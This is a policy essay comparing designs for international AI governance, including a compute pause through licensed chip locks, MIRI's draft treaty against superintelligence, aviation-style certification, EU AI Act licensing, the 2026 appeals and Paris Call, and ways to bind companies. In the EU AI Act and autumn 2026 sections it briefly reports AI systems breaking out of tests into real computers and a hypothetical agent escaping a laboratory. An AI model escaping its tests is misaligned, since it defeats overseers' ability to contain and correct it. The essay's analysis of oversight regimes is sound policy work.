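A stricter design would let an authority stop the largest training runs everywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how this "Compute Pause Button" might work. Ideally, every state would join. Governments would limit the production and sale of chips, record who held them and require sellers to check their customers. Some chips would be built to stop after a set number of operations, and others to work only with a digital license that had to be renewed. To order a pause, the authority would stop renewing licenses for training above a threshold.

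The choice of threshold is awkward. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures common in regulatory proposals: 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The second is about the peak speed of 101,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of that speed, such a cluster would complete the first in

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. A rule for clusters alone would therefore come far too late, and regulators would have to count operations as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given standard with less compute than before.

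Chips already in use have no such locks, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware is not ready. Even if every new chip had a lock and the world's AI computing power doubled every year, unlocked chips would still supply a quarter of the total after two years. If the United States and China could each veto using the locks, either could keep training through an emergency. If neither could, a majority of other states could halt the two countries' largest industry, which neither government is likely to accept. Baruch's plan to remove the veto met the same resistance.

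### A treaty against superintelligence

The draft agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 goes further. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

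These limits are very low. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would begin at a twentieth of that amount. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to reach that threshold.

The ban on research follows from the limit on training. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after four years a permitted run would match one of

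3^4 × 10^24 = 8.1 × 10^25

operations today, or four times GPT-4's. But the research ban would be hard to verify.

The coalition would deny chips to states that did not join. If it believed any state was building superintelligence, its members could use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, force. The draft has the strongest enforcement measures of any proposal here, but a threat of force against a nuclear power is no more credible than it was under MAIM.

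The benefit of joining is survival, so the draft would attract only governments that think superintelligence would probably kill people on a huge scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The draft is most useful as an account of what a real halt would require and as a text that governments could use after a disaster.

### Certification on the aviation model

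Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear model, argue in AI Frontiers that governments should adapt institutions that manage widely available technologies. They mention the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the UN treaty on the law of the sea. They think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work.

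The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states but cannot ground an aircraft. It writes safety standards, which each state applies to its own airlines, and audits how well states apply them. Other governments impose the penalties. In 2014, for example, the United States downgraded India's safety rating, which prevented Indian airlines from adding American routes until India hired more inspectors and regained its rating the next year.

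In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries. Members could refuse goods made with AI from an uncertified country and refuse to sell that country chips. Belfield contrasts this with his own plan for an IAEA-like agency, which would inspect companies and data centres.

An AI agency modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would ask less of governments, because foreign auditors would examine a regulator's work rather than a company's secrets. This approach would suit ordinary commercial risks. But airlines accept common rules because they cannot land abroad without following them, while a state racing for military advantage needs no one's permission to use its own AI system. ICAO's founding treaty also does not apply to military aircraft, so an AI treaty that copied it would leave out the military uses that rivals fear most.

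### National licensing linked across borders

Governments can also regulate AI at home and gradually link their regulatory systems. Belfield sketches how domestic rules might tighten, first requiring developers to notify the government of a large training run, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval before starting. Regulators could also require a license to release a model.

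The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, test it for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, send independent experts to evaluate a model and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, which matters because the threshold goes out of date so quickly.

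The law applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. It does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory during a test might therefore fall outside it. Europe can set conditions for selling a model there, but these would barely restrict what a company could build if it were willing to leave the European market.

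Linking such systems would save developers from repeating the same tests in every country. Similarly, American and European drug regulators already accept each other's inspections of many medicine factories. The main link for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, in which Britain, the United States, Japan and others compare testing methods. The network has no authority over companies, but its work could still become the technical basis of a treaty, as Belfield hopes, because governments would already agree on how to measure a dangerous capability.

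### The calls of autumn 2026

In 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, told CyberScoop that talk of a strong international regime was perhaps "ahead of [its] time". By September 2026 several AI systems had broken out of tests and into real computers, and leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had cited such incidents in a joint appeal. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories include Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

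The appeal came mainly from middle powers. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes text messages between the prime ministers of Norway and Canada that helped start it. The article reports that Canada's Mark Carney wants a global "technology stability" body, and that leaders said Washington was reluctant to act. Two days after the appeal, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

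The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The list stayed open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI.

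Governments and companies agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The signers agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The Dutch version lists verification among the urgent tasks. The Canadian version does not use the word, and neither version specifies who would verify what.

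Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. The criticism is fair, but the Call did get promises from companies that build frontier models, which a declaration by governments alone could not have done.

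In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can inspect or punish anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed over American objections, gives all countries the same evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country take part in discussions.

On 23 November, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A year is very little time for this. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it did not open until July 1957, even though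 both superpowers came to support it. States might agree on a shared vocabulary for incidents and tests by November 2027, but they could not set up an inspectorate by then.

### The designs compared

The table sets the six designs against the five parts of the nuclear regime.

| Design | Controllable item | Verification | Supplier controls | Enforcement | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like agency | The largest training runs | Agency monitors, later inspectors | None without a second treaty | Reports of violations | Help with using AI |
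| Secure Chips Agreement and Chips for Peace | Advanced chips | The agency and a chip registry | Exports only to compliant states | No new chips | Chips and, in Chips for Peace, wider benefits |
| Compute pause | Chips and the operations they perform | Registry, audits and locks in the chips | Limits on exports and production | Chips stop working; fines and seizures | Protection from catastrophe |
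| MIRI's draft treaty | Training, chips and research | Monitored sites, interviews and intelligence | No chips for outsiders | Sanctions, sabotage and force | Protection from catastrophe; existing AI stays in use |
| Aviation-style certification | National rules | Audits of governments | Optional ban on exporting chips | Loss of trade | Access to markets |
| Linked national licensing | Models on sale | National regulators and testers | None | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Fewer repeated tests |

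The strictest designs, a pause or a ban, offer governments the least in return for joining, because they provide only protection from a danger that many governments doubt. Designs with ordinary commercial rewards are easier to join, but they control products and national rules rather than the capability itself. The chip agreement comes closest to the NPT because chips serve as the item under control, the reward and the penalty. But if China or a cheaper kind of AI hardware ended the members' control of supply, all three would weaken.

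Governments could use more than one of these institutions. Certification could cover commercial models while a chip agreement covered the largest data centres. Governments would struggle to start with the strictest design and add the rewards for joining later, because states would have no reason to join until then.

### How to bind the companies

Making companies obey an AI treaty should be easier than it sounds, because by Belfield's count only five to ten can build frontier models, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. The June order against Anthropic showed that the US government can stop a leading company within hours, though it may not want to do so on behalf of an international agency.

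So far the United States has relied mostly on voluntary commitments from companies. In September 2026 President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen allies asked the US Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In their letter, ARI (2026), they argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

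Companies are least likely to keep a promise when doing so is expensive. A company that delays a model for safety tests loses customers to one that does not, so even a careful company may prefer a law that imposes the same delay on its rivals. This is one reason to take the executives' appeal to the UN seriously, though large companies can also afford regulation better than small ones.

The penalty for breaking a law must also be in proportion to the gain. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion, the largest European fine is €900 million. If the company could earn €2 billion by releasing a model three months early, without the required tests, that fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. A year's exclusion from a European market worth €6 billion would deter it if the chance of exclusion were more than one in three. The Commission's power to withdraw models therefore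 matters more than its fines.

Governments have two further ways to influence companies. A state can make a developer's supply of chips depend on whether it has a license, which would work even if the developer sold nothing in that state. It can also make developers pay for the harm they cause. Under nuclear liability treaties, a plant's operator must carry insurance and pay for an accident up to a limit, even if it was not at fault. Signers of the Paris Call recognise the need to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but have not done so.

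Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a US-led project, owned jointly by allied governments and companies, that would carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities. This would make the developers easier to inspect, but the Chinese government would see it as an alliance built to win the AI race.

### Which states should go first

A broad treaty from the start would be more legitimate and much slower. The NPT took effect once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it, without waiting for France or China. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. If each of 44 states had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so is only

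0.98^44 ≈ 41 per cent.

A treaty can also have many members but lack the states it most needs to constrain. More than 70 countries have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has. An AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly have little effect on frontier models, although Europe's market and the chip supply chain would give the treaty's members more influence than members of the nuclear ban have.

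Limits on capability therefore require the United States and China to agree first or very early. In 2023 Trager doubted that they could, telling CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important to their security when they had no military substitute for it. Cold War history suggests that it would be easier to begin by keeping the technology from spreading to other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop other countries from getting the bomb, four years before they limited their own missiles.

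Washington and Beijing could start by restricting AI capabilities that neither wants criminals or terrorists to have. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and the United States controls the supply of the best chips. China could require its developers to withhold the weights of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, in return for a reliable supply of chips. The deal would need little inspection, since anyone can see whether a company has published its weights. Beijing might still refuse, because open models win Chinese companies users around the world. The deal would also require Washington to give a rival more computing power.

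Middle powers would have good reason to object if the United States and China agreed to restrict open models, because they can fall back on free Chinese models when American companies or officials deny them access. In the 1960s, the superpowers drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and non-nuclear states accepted it only after adding their own demands. The equivalent demand now would be guaranteed access to defensive models, under published criteria and with a right of appeal, before open models disappear.
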